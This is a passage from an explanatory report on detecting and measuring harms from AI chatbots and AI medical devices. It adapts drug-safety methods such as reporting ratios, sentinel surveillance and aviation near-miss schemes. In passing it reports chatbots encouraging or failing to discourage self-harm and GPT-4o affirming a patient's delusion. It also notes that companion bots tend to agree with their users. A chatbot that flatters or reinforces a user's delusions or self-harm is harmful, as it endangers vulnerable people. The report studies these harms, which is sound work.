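Asking patients about AI use is probably the cheapest step to improve. Getting every harmed person to a professional would take many more appointments and achieve less. Reporting four times as often would have the same effect as asking everyone, but it usually takes training or new software, whereas a clinic can add a question about AI to a form that new patients already fill in. The question may also help the patient, even if nobody sends a report. Some patients will hide their chatbot use. If half did, asking everyone would produce 1.2 reports instead of 2.4.

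The 6% may be too low. Hazell and Shakir's figure covers reactions that researchers found by searching, including some that the patient's own doctor never recognised. The example already allows for missed cases at an earlier step, so it may count some of them twice. If professionals reported half of the cases they recognised, the expected number of reports would be 5, and asking everyone would raise it to 20. Asking everyone multiplies the number of reports by four at either rate.

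### Training visits

The best-known attempt to raise reporting is a trial of training for doctors in northern Portugal (Figueiras et al., 2006, *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*). It covered all the region's national health service doctors. The researchers randomly assigned whole areas rather than individual doctors, which made trained doctors less likely to pass on what they learnt to the comparison group. Four areas with 1,388 doctors received the training, and 11 areas with 5,063 doctors did not.

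The training was a one-hour visit between March and July 2004, based on knowledge gaps found in an earlier study. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doctors also received a reminder card and a report form.

Reporting rose about tenfold compared with the other areas. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 27.5, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold and reports with a strong causal link about ninefold, so the increase wasn't limited to trivial or doubtful reports. The effect was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months.

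Before the training, though, the trained group sent only 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors per year, or about one for every 130 doctors. The training added about 90 per 1,000, or still only one extra report a year for every 11 doctors. If all 1,388 doctors attended, the training took 1,388 hours of their time and produced roughly 125 extra reports in a year.

Later trials mostly found smaller effects. Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues combined five randomised trials, including this one, and found that education multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7. Four of the trials were in Portugal. The fifth, in Spain, used a 25-minute group session with printed material and raised reporting by only 65%, so the Portuguese results may not fully apply in other countries.

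Workshops increased reporting more than telephone calls did, but their effect faded. They raised the odds of a report 17-fold in the first four months, but the increase had fallen to 4-fold by eight months and about 3-fold by sixteen months. Phone calls had no clear effect after the first four months. The Israeli study *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* found that posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders raised the odds of reporting 74-fold at one medical centre, though this effect also gradually declined. Training for AI harms would probably need repeating every year, and more often if the products or reporting routes changed.

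### Easier forms and better feedback

A simpler reporting form doesn't depend on doctors remembering what they were taught about reporting. *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of seven projects that used software or email to encourage reporting, and found that reports roughly doubled.

| Project | Reports before | Reports after | Increase |
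|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated emails to staff, Sweden | 89 | 111 | 25% |
| Reporting form inside GPs' record system, UK | 3,279 | 4,716 | 44% |
| Links to the form in hospital records, Portugal | 82 | 212 | 159% |
| Help with completing the report, Denmark | 30 | 162 | 440% |

The Danish project did best, probably because it took most of the work away from the doctor, but it was the smallest of the four. The combined figure compares reports before and after each change, so some of the rise might have happened without the changes. The British pilot was large, and *UK veterinary professionals’ perceptions and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting* notes that it led to a wider rollout in general practice.

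In British Columbia, a system called ActionADE builds reporting into the records clinicians already keep. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* explains that health authorities can use it to send reports of serious drug reactions to Health Canada automatically. This directly addresses the problem of the 35-field form.

The evidence on feedback is weaker. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which professionals named a personal reply as a reason to report, but this doesn't show that replies increase reporting. Still, it seems sensible for anyone who collects AI reports to reply. One participant in the MHRA's research compared the Yellow Card website to "a black box" and wondered what happened after a report went in. An AI company could at least tell a psychiatrist who reported a failure whether it had reproduced the failure and whether the current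 model still had it.

All of these trials and projects concerned medicines, and the training trials involved only doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Teachers and social workers may respond differently, and they have no patient record to hold the form. For clinicians, the two cheapest improvements, putting the form in the patient record and asking patients about chatbots, would work best together. The record system can fill in a drug's name from the prescription, but it has no chatbot's name to fill in unless someone has asked the patient and recorded the answer.

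## How do single reports become a warning?

Better reporting would give regulators and AI companies more separate accounts, any of which might be a coincidence. Analysts of drug reports sometimes find a signal in a few cases so striking that they don't need statistics. At other times, a computer finds that one kind of harm is reported unusually often with one product. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, held 44 million reports in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, so nobody can read them all. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's screening method, which gives priority to both statistical excesses and informative groups of cases.

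### A few striking cases

McBride's letter about thalidomide relied on a few striking cases. Such cases are convincing when the harm is very rare without the product, the timing fits and the patients resemble one another. The bromism case is almost enough by itself, because doctors already know that bromide is poisonous.

A few cases of delusions are less convincing, because people also develop delusions without chatbots. They would be more convincing if five patients at different hospitals held the same odd belief, and each transcript showed the chatbot introducing it in nearly the same words. An analyst could notice this only by reading the full accounts. For the same reason, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, call the written narrative an essential part of a report.

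### An excess among many reports

The usual statistical method is disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms reported for one product with the mix reported for all the others. In an invented example, a regulator has 1,000 reports about chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 20 | 780 | 800 |

Delusions make up 15% of the reports about chatbot A and 2.5% of the reports about the others. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

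PRR = (30 / 200) / (20 / 800) = 0.15 / 0.025 = 6

The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot, because if A just had more users, it would get more reports of every kind and the ratio would stay about the same.

Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual thresholds as a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance less than one time in 20. In this example, it is about 50. Some analysts instead require the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. Here the interval is about 3.5 to 10.3, so chatbot A meets both standards.

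Cutroneo and colleagues treat the PRR as a first screen for choosing which reports analysts should read, and they advise against using it to rank the safety of different products. A PRR of 6 doesn't mean that A's users are six times as likely to become deluded. The method also works poorly for harms that are common anyway, such as heart attacks and probably depression.

The comparison also needs a varied collection of reports. If every product in the collection has many reports of delusions, as might happen with the Human Line Project's accounts, no product stands out.

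Many delusion reports about one product can also mask a signal for another. Suppose chatbot B, one of the "other" chatbots in the table, has 100 reports, five of them about delusions. That is 5%, the same share as among the remaining 900 reports, so B's ratio is 1. But 30 of the 45 delusion reports in that comparison group concern A. Without A, the group's share drops to 15 in 700, and B's ratio rises to 2.3. Five reports are still too few to pass the chi-square threshold, but somebody should read them. If most reports of AI-associated delusions concern ChatGPT, they could mask signals for smaller products in the same way.

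### Other ways to reach a ratio of 6

Publicity could produce the same table. Before a newspaper runs a story about chatbot A and delusions, A has 174 reports, and four of them (2.3%) describe delusions, a share similar to that of other products. The story reminds 26 psychiatrists of patients they never reported, and each now files a report. A then has 30 delusion reports out of 200, though nobody else has become ill. The 26 cases may be genuine, but the ratio is misleading because the story improved reporting for only one product and one harm.

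Similarly, after cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle breakdown also rose for related drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues add that recent studies have found publicity less of a problem than once thought. Still, *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, warns that people may report suicidality more readily than less conspicuous harms. Most press coverage of chatbots concerns suicide and psychosis.

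The ratio of 6 could also arise because chatbot A's users are more vulnerable. For example, A might be a companion app that appeals to people who have been ill before. In this example, 120 of A's 200 reports concern people with a previous psychotic illness, compared with 80 of the 800 reports about other chatbots. In both groups, a quarter of the reports about people with a previous illness describe delusions, which gives 30 for A and 20 for the others. None of the remaining reports describe delusions. If the analyst compares only people with a previous illness, the ratio is 1.

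The third possibility is that some reports are duplicates. If a doctor, a parent, a school and a lawyer all report the same teenager, there are four reports about one patient. If A's 30 delusion reports concerned only four patients, its ratio would fall from 6 to 0.9. One event can produce that many reports, as the 30 complaints over the Tumbler Ridge shooting show. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news-based monitor for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

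Drug databases have fewer duplicates, but these are concentrated in the best-known cases. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of reports in VigiBase are duplicates, rising to 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published articles. Duplicates are hard to match because their basic details often differ. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* still concludes that removing them imperfectly is probably better than leaving them in.

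Lawsuits can distort a ratio far more. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 20.7 million reports to the FDA, the US medicines regulator, for drugs linked to bone death. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that is the subject of mass litigation, had a reporting odds ratio (a measure similar to the PRR) of 157.9. Lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. When the researchers used only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.3. In a Canadian database with fewer lawyers' reports, it was 6.2, though with a wide margin of error.

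That is a good argument for collecting professionals' reports about AI and recording each reporter's job. As more people sue AI companies, lawyers and their clients may supply much of the data. If the reporters' jobs are recorded, an analyst can check whether the excess remains in the psychiatrists' reports alone.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

A recent drug investigation shows how long it can take to find out whether an excess is real. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a group that includes semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy. The individual reports didn't settle the matter because, according to the FDA (2024), they often contained too little information and other things in the patients' lives could have explained the events.

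*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found that suicidal thoughts appeared more often than expected in reports about semaglutide. The excess disappeared when the researchers left out patients who were also taking antidepressants. People with depression may have been more likely to have such thoughts regardless of the drug, or the drug may have affected them differently.

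The FDA then combined data from 91 trials of 107,910 patients and found no greater risk with GLP-1 drugs than with a placebo. It also searched insurance records for 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another kind of diabetes drug. Self-harm was no more common with the GLP-1 drugs. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from their labels.

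Suicide and self-injury still make up a larger share of spontaneous reports for semaglutide than for tirzepatide, a newer drug. In *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026) examined European reports about people taking the drugs for weight loss. These events appeared in 141 of 9,423 reports for semaglutide and 47 of 8,360 for tirzepatide, an odds ratio of 2.7. This doesn't contradict the FDA, which compared the drugs with a placebo and with other diabetes treatments, not with each other. Semaglutide is also better known, which may have prompted more reports.

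The investigation took two and a half years, even with dozens of trials and the insurance records of millions of people. Researchers have nothing comparable for chatbots. Insurers have records of who collected a prescription, but not of who uses ChatGPT.

### From counts to rates

The insurance study was useful because it included people who took the drugs and came to no harm. Simple counts of AI incidents leave out people who used AI without harm. Mengesha and colleagues found two entries about chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but over the same period many more people began using chatbots and journalists became more interested in the subject.

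To separate these effects, they estimated harm and exposure independently. They defined exposure as conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, whether or not the user was hurt.

The estimate of exposed conversations starts with ChatGPT's published user numbers, the share of its users in the United States and its share of chatbot web traffic. These figures suggest that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The estimate then multiplies those user counts by 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

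Finally, they multiplied the result by the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's default model. They set this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
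| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each exposure becomes less dangerous. Total harm can still rise, and here it rose by about two-thirds. They call the pattern "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure are both rising.

The last row adds little new information because harm per exposure is the assumed share of bad replies, averaged over the year. The result for 2024 is 0.60 because the researchers assumed 60%.

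Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Between July and December, the estimated number of users grew by about half, while the assumed share of bad replies fell from 60% to 8%. Those figures imply that harmful conversations per month fell by roughly four-fifths over that period, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

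### Does the fall survive different assumptions?

The calculation applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. A pessimistic version is easy to try. Let the other products handle a third of the 12 million conversations in 2025, and let their share of bad replies stay at 60% all year:

(8 million × 0.33 + 4 million × 0.60) / 12 million ≈ 0.42

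That is still well below 0.60. The result would be about 0.55 even if the other products had replied badly in all 4 million of those conversations. So the direction doesn't change, provided the other products were about as bad as ChatGPT in 2024.

An average can hide a serious problem in one group. Companion products such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, up from 28 million, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Users of these products may also bring up suicide more often than ChatGPT users do.

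The 60% is harder to defend. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If the real error rates were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. Harm per exposure would still have fallen by 44%, as long as the test inflated the rates by the same factor for every model.

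OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. A new model can look better on these tests without having improved, simply because it fails in different conversations.

The clinicians who compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction. If the clinicians' figure is more accurate, harm per exposure in 2025 was probably nearer 0.45 than 0.33. ChatGPT's replies very likely improved, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

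Mengesha and colleagues also estimated their own uncertainty by drawing random values many times, letting each harm estimate vary by roughly a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by roughly a factor of 1.5. This gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

These weights include a penalty for uncertainty about direction. Without it, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per exposure fell, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses.

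Better data makes a large difference to the result. For self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes, the same method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove more than three times as far, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

The self-harm calculation used no reports from psychiatrists or teachers. Mengesha and colleagues think this kind of harm is too private and widespread to measure through individual reports, and that measuring it requires surveys and company data. Professionals could still help estimate how often a bad reply leads to an injury, which the calculation leaves out.

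### Labelling a harm by phase

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each type of AI harm by its phase, as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic when case counts were incomplete.

| Phase | Pattern after allowing for use |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents yet, perhaps because nobody has detected any |
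| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents without sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | A steady but lower rate, with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Few incidents, mostly minor |

A regulator could use the phases to decide how to respond to a harm before knowing its exact rate. It might only monitor a harm that is still rare, but send investigators when one is expanding rapidly. The labels also describe how far a harm has spread, whereas "mitigating" describes only the change between two periods.

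However, a computer can't assign the phases reliably from news reports. Abraham and colleagues tested this with self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads. They assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, and once from the official records. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.06). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the official records had at least one collision in every month.

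Abraham and colleagues therefore want panels of experts to decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. They show that someone who reads the incident reports and knows the industry can pick out important changes, such as the arrival and departure of Cruise's robotaxis in California. However, they had already analysed the official records, so the test wasn't blind.

Their second example, deepfakes, shows how much judgement a label can involve. They had no count of how many people make deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight free software tools instead. After this adjustment, the risk rose in March 2022, well before the surge in raw counts in 2023, and stayed high for 43 months. Their six-phase rules gave the label "endemic, mitigated", but they chose "endemic, unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce the harm in a lasting way.

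AI-associated delusions would be a difficult case for such a panel. The growth in reports during 2025 looks like rapid expansion, but chatbot use, press coverage and staff awareness all grew too. A reasonable panel might choose "rapid expansion" provisionally, because more people could be harmed while it waited, and say what evidence would change its mind. Psychiatrists on the panel could help judge whether they were seeing more of these patients or just asking about chatbot use more often.

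Labels need to be chosen carefully because they spread quickly. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story that described the post as a study.

### Sentinel surveillance

Spontaneous reports leave out people who use chatbots heavily and stay well, since nobody has a reason to report them. In sentinel surveillance, a health authority chooses a few sites where staff ask everyone the same questions and record the answers whether or not anything is wrong, so the data include these people too.

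Suppose 20 psychiatric clinics see 10,000 new patients in a year and ask all of them about their chatbot use. The clinics find 2,000 heavy users, of whom 160 (8%) have delusions. Among the other 8,000 patients, 400 (5%) have delusions, so the rate among heavy users is 1.6 times as high. If doctors reported 6% of the cases among heavy users, as in a typical study of drug reactions, a spontaneous reporting system would receive about ten reports and no information about the other 9,990 patients.

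Symptoms leading to heavy use could still explain the 1.6, though staff could ask which came first. If they repeated the same questions every three months, they could also follow the rate over time. A newspaper story would affect these figures much less than it affects spontaneous reports, though it might still make patients more willing to mention a chatbot.

Despite its name, the FDA's Sentinel System, which supplied the insurance study of GLP-1 drugs, is a different kind of surveillance that searches existing records on millions of people. A sentinel network for chatbots would have to collect the information itself, because existing records rarely mention chatbots.

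The same idea would work for AI tools that professionals use. A few councils could compare a random sample of AI-drafted social work notes with the recordings. If they found 12 serious errors in 4,000 drafts, the rate would be three per 1,000, and they could check whether it changed after a software update. Several schools could ask every pupil in one year group about companion chatbots, including the pupils nobody is worried about.

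Sentinel sites are poor at finding very rare harms. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, a network that sees 10,000 patients has a 37% chance of missing it. An alert doctor outside the network would be more likely to report another case of bromide poisoning. The sites may also be unusual, because the clinics most willing to take part may already have an interest in AI. Clinics also can't count people who never seek help.

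### Models that change every few weeks

A yearly rate for "ChatGPT" combines several models that may behave differently. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 77% of the time and the October version 91%. If clinicians write only "GPT-5" in a report, no one can use it to tell whether patients did better after the update.

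The 30 delusion reports about chatbot A are more informative if they include dates and versions. If 24 of them involve a version that handled only 12% of A's conversations that year, something is probably wrong with that version, because it would have about four reports if they were spread evenly across conversations. The developer could then look for what changed from the previous version. But probably only the developer knows each version's share of conversations, so outside analysts would need the company to disclose it.

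Dates would also allow an independent check on a company's test scores. If an update really improves replies about self-harm, self-harm should make up a smaller share of reports about conversations held after the update. Publicity or a change in users could still distort the comparison, but the evidence would come from real patients rather than test cases the company chose.

Analysts need the dates of use as well as the date of the report, because a chatbot version may be replaced before the report arrives. In the AI Incident Database, the average delay for self-driving car incidents was 170 days, according to Abraham and colleagues. With a similar delay, a chatbot version that lasted six weeks would no longer be in use when the report arrived.

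Even then, some cases will involve more than one model version. The UCSF patient's account moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between her two episodes, and a delusion that grows over several weeks could span an update. OpenAI also sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so the model named on the user's screen may not be the one that replied. If the report includes the exact times of the conversation, the company may be able to look up which model replied.

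Dividing reports by version also leaves fewer in each group. Thirty reports spread evenly over ten versions give three for each, which is the minimum for a disproportionality analysis. Analysts could start with broader groups, such as all versions before a major update and all versions after it, and look at individual versions only when one group stands out.

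## Do the reporting systems for drugs, devices, aircraft and consumer goods work for AI?

The United States already uses its reporting system for medical devices to track some AI. Manufacturers of devices that contain AI must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, as other device makers do. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), along with voluntary reports from clinicians and patients. The AI devices mostly read scans, run tests or monitor patients. They have a fixed purpose and a known manufacturer, so they should be easier to track than chatbots.

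### AI devices in the FDA's database

In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices with AI. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and about a third contained too little information to judge. An earlier study of 266 reports also found that the algorithm was seldom the obvious cause. According to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of those events involved problems getting the right data into the device, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms.

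Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. These products may not be the most dangerous, because their makers may report more diligently than others. A fair comparison also requires knowing how often people use each product.

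The categories can mislead too. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both deaths were in users of the glucose meter, and both reports indicated that the meter wasn't responsible. The only two reports about a system for monitoring hospital patients remotely were filed as malfunctions, although in each case the system had failed to send an emergency alert.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. An analyst who wanted only professionals' reports, as Qi and colleagues did with the HIV drug, would have to discard most of the data.

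*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers about twice as many reports, with 1,852 on 1,247 AI devices up to July 2025. A language model chose a code for the problem in each report without seeing the manufacturer's choice. Human reviewers then compared the two codes in a sample of reports where they differed. When the reviewers had a preference, they chose the model's code 74% of the time. In many reports about one ultrasound scanner, for example, the manufacturer had chosen "poor quality image", but the text described a broken probe. Someone who counted the codes without reading the text could mistake a hardware fault for a failure of the AI.

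Some AI devices have hardly any reports. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 stand-alone software devices, mostly for radiology, in product categories with no reports or recalls. Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of those categories, so the count of zero may be slightly too low. But some of this software is used to detect cancers and broken bones, and it must sometimes miss them. Hardian Health thinks the most likely explanation is that neither users nor manufacturers report the errors.

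Better forms wouldn't catch every fault, because some don't show up in individual cases. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine the device giving the same 80% to 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. About 80 should have had it, so the device is badly wrong. But each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, looks like one of the expected exceptions, so no doctor has an obvious reason to report any of them.

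### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. By then it had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received eight reports about it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found at least 100 reports since the change. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured by November 2025. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of one patient's skull, and two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

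Reports about TruDi rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi, and if that number also rose ninefold, the risk per operation didn't change. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one event, and it warns that reports alone can't establish blame.

Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent described the AI feature as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and finding the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Most of the reports allege that TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place, an error that could have come from a part of the system other than the AI.

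The FDA dealt with at least one fault without settling the question about AI. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that in September 2023, Acclarent told customers to stop using TruDi with a particular curette, a scraping instrument, until they had installed software version 2.3.2. Two builds of version 2.3.1 could show the curette's tip in the wrong place on the screen, which might lead to skull damage or a leak of fluid from around the brain. The recall covered 141 units. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change", and the record mentions neither AI nor the strokes. In October 2025, Integra began another recall because certain combinations of parts might make TruDi less accurate (FDA, 2025).

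The wider public heard about the injuries years later. The two strokes followed operations in June 2022 and May 2023, and the Reuters investigation came out in 2026. The AI Incident Database's entry on the second stroke, *Incident 1528* (2026), dates from June of that year.

### Aviation and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead.

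Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can describe unsafe events in their own words to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives any fine or licence suspension for people who report within 10 days, did not break the rules deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

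This model would suit AI tools in hospitals and social work well. The nurse who notices that a drafted note omits an allergy is in much the same position as the United crew. She has seen the error, nobody has been hurt, and she may worry about getting a colleague into trouble. A telephone call could also supply the dates and software versions that are missing from so many FDA reports, which are useless without them. Telling every other hospital with the same software about one hospital's near miss could prevent an injury.

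NASA's reporting system would work less well for chatbots. NASA can make a flight report anonymous by removing a few details, but a six-week conversation about a man's employer, marriage and fears is hard to disguise without removing what makes it informative. The promise of protection from penalties also offers little to a psychiatrist who did nothing wrong. She would still benefit from an independent organisation reading her report, especially if that organisation warned other psychiatrists.

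Like other voluntary schemes, NASA's can't show how often anything happens. It also has no power over airlines or aircraft makers, so it depends on the FAA to act on its alerts.

### Injuries in emergency departments

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, collects injury data from hospital records without waiting for doctors to report injuries. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) uses a random sample of about 100 hospitals with emergency departments. Trained coders go through the departments' records and enter every injury that involved a consumer product, whether or not the product was defective. Each entry includes the product, the diagnosis, the patient's age and a short description.

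Each hospital in the sample represents a number of similar hospitals, and that number is its weight. To estimate the national total, the Commission multiplies each hospital's cases by its weight and adds up the results:

national estimate = sum of (cases at each hospital × that hospital's weight)

If a hospital with a weight of 60 treats four people for trampoline injuries, it adds 240 injuries to the estimate. The estimate should represent the whole country because the Commission chose the hospitals at random. Spontaneous reports can't guarantee this, however many there are. The estimate is a count of injuries, not a rate per user, so analysts also need to estimate how many people own trampolines.

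The system works because patients usually say what injured them, for example that they broke a wrist falling off a trampoline. The man with bromism didn't mention ChatGPT when he arrived, and coders can only enter products that appear in the patient's record. If a sample of emergency departments routinely asked patients with new psychosis, self-harm or poisoning about AI, this would be one of the better ways to count severe chatbot harms. Unlike a network of interested clinics, the departments would be a random sample.

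The sample would still miss people who go straight to a psychiatrist, people who die before reaching hospital, and anyone whose marriage or schoolwork suffers without a medical emergency. Like a sentinel network, it also detects rare harms poorly, and the Commission treats national estimates below 1,200 injuries as unreliable. The sample adds little for hospital software, because hospitals can check the software's output directly.

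### What car makers must file

In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a claims researcher at the insurer State Farm, wrote to the US road safety regulator about 21 failures of one type of Firestone tyre. He was an outside professional with good evidence, but the regulator didn't open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had covered the story. Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August. It then emerged that Ford had already begun replacing the tyres on cars in the Gulf states and elsewhere. That same year, Congress passed a law that led to compulsory early-warning reports.

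The regulator doesn't have to wait for a car company to admit a defect, because large car makers must now send it data every three months. They report how many vehicles of each model and year they have produced, and list every claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also supply counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from their own staff and dealers, sorted by the part of the car involved.

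Production figures make complaint counts much more useful. Suppose car model A has 40 complaints about its brakes and model B has 20, but the company has built 400,000 of A and 50,000 of B. That is 10 complaints per 100,000 cars for A and 40 for B, so the regulator should look at B first.

An AI company could supply a similar table for each version of its chatbot, listing users and conversations, alleged injuries, complaints by type, and letters from professionals. If 50 psychiatrists wrote to the company about delusions, the regulator would see 50 letters, even if the company thought each one was a coincidence.

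But the data don't help if nobody acts on them. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting engine power and disabling the airbags. In 2007 the regulator's staff proposed investigating airbag failures in some of these cars, but the agency decided against it. The recalls began only in 2014, and the company's compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. The defect was hard to identify partly because a faulty switch could look like an airbag problem. Reports of a chatbot's harms could be scattered in the same way, with one complaint filed under self-harm, another under medical advice, and a third, about a deluded user who had spent thousands on the service, under billing.

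### Which features carry over to AI?

The systems for drugs, devices, aircraft and consumer goods depend on features that AI products have to different degrees.

| Feature | Hospital AI tool | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable product identity | Partly | Weak, unless the developer helps |
| Known intended use | Yes | No |
| Responsible seller | Usually | Usually, but not for downloaded models |
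| Recognisable injury | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Exposure count | Possible, but seldom collected | The developer has it |
| Power to recall | Yes, if it is a medical device | Easy for the developer, harder for regulators |

TruDi's recall record shows that regulators can identify AI software down to the exact build, but they don't often do so. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at databases from 20 regulators and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI. The same product may have different names in different countries, and evidence about an old version may not apply to the current one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received a software update. Identifying a chatbot's version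 is harder still and usually takes the developer's help.

A hospital tool has a stated purpose, so a user can tell when it fails. Someone reported to the FDA that prenatal ultrasound software had mislabelled parts of the fetus. The software's owner, Samsung Medison, says the report doesn't indicate a safety problem, but both sides agree on what the software is for. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable standard, because people use it for recipes, tax returns and help with grief. When GPT-4o told the UCSF patient she was "at the edge of something", it was doing roughly what she had asked. A regulator would have to define failure for each kind of harm, such as endorsing a delusion, rather than for the product as a whole.

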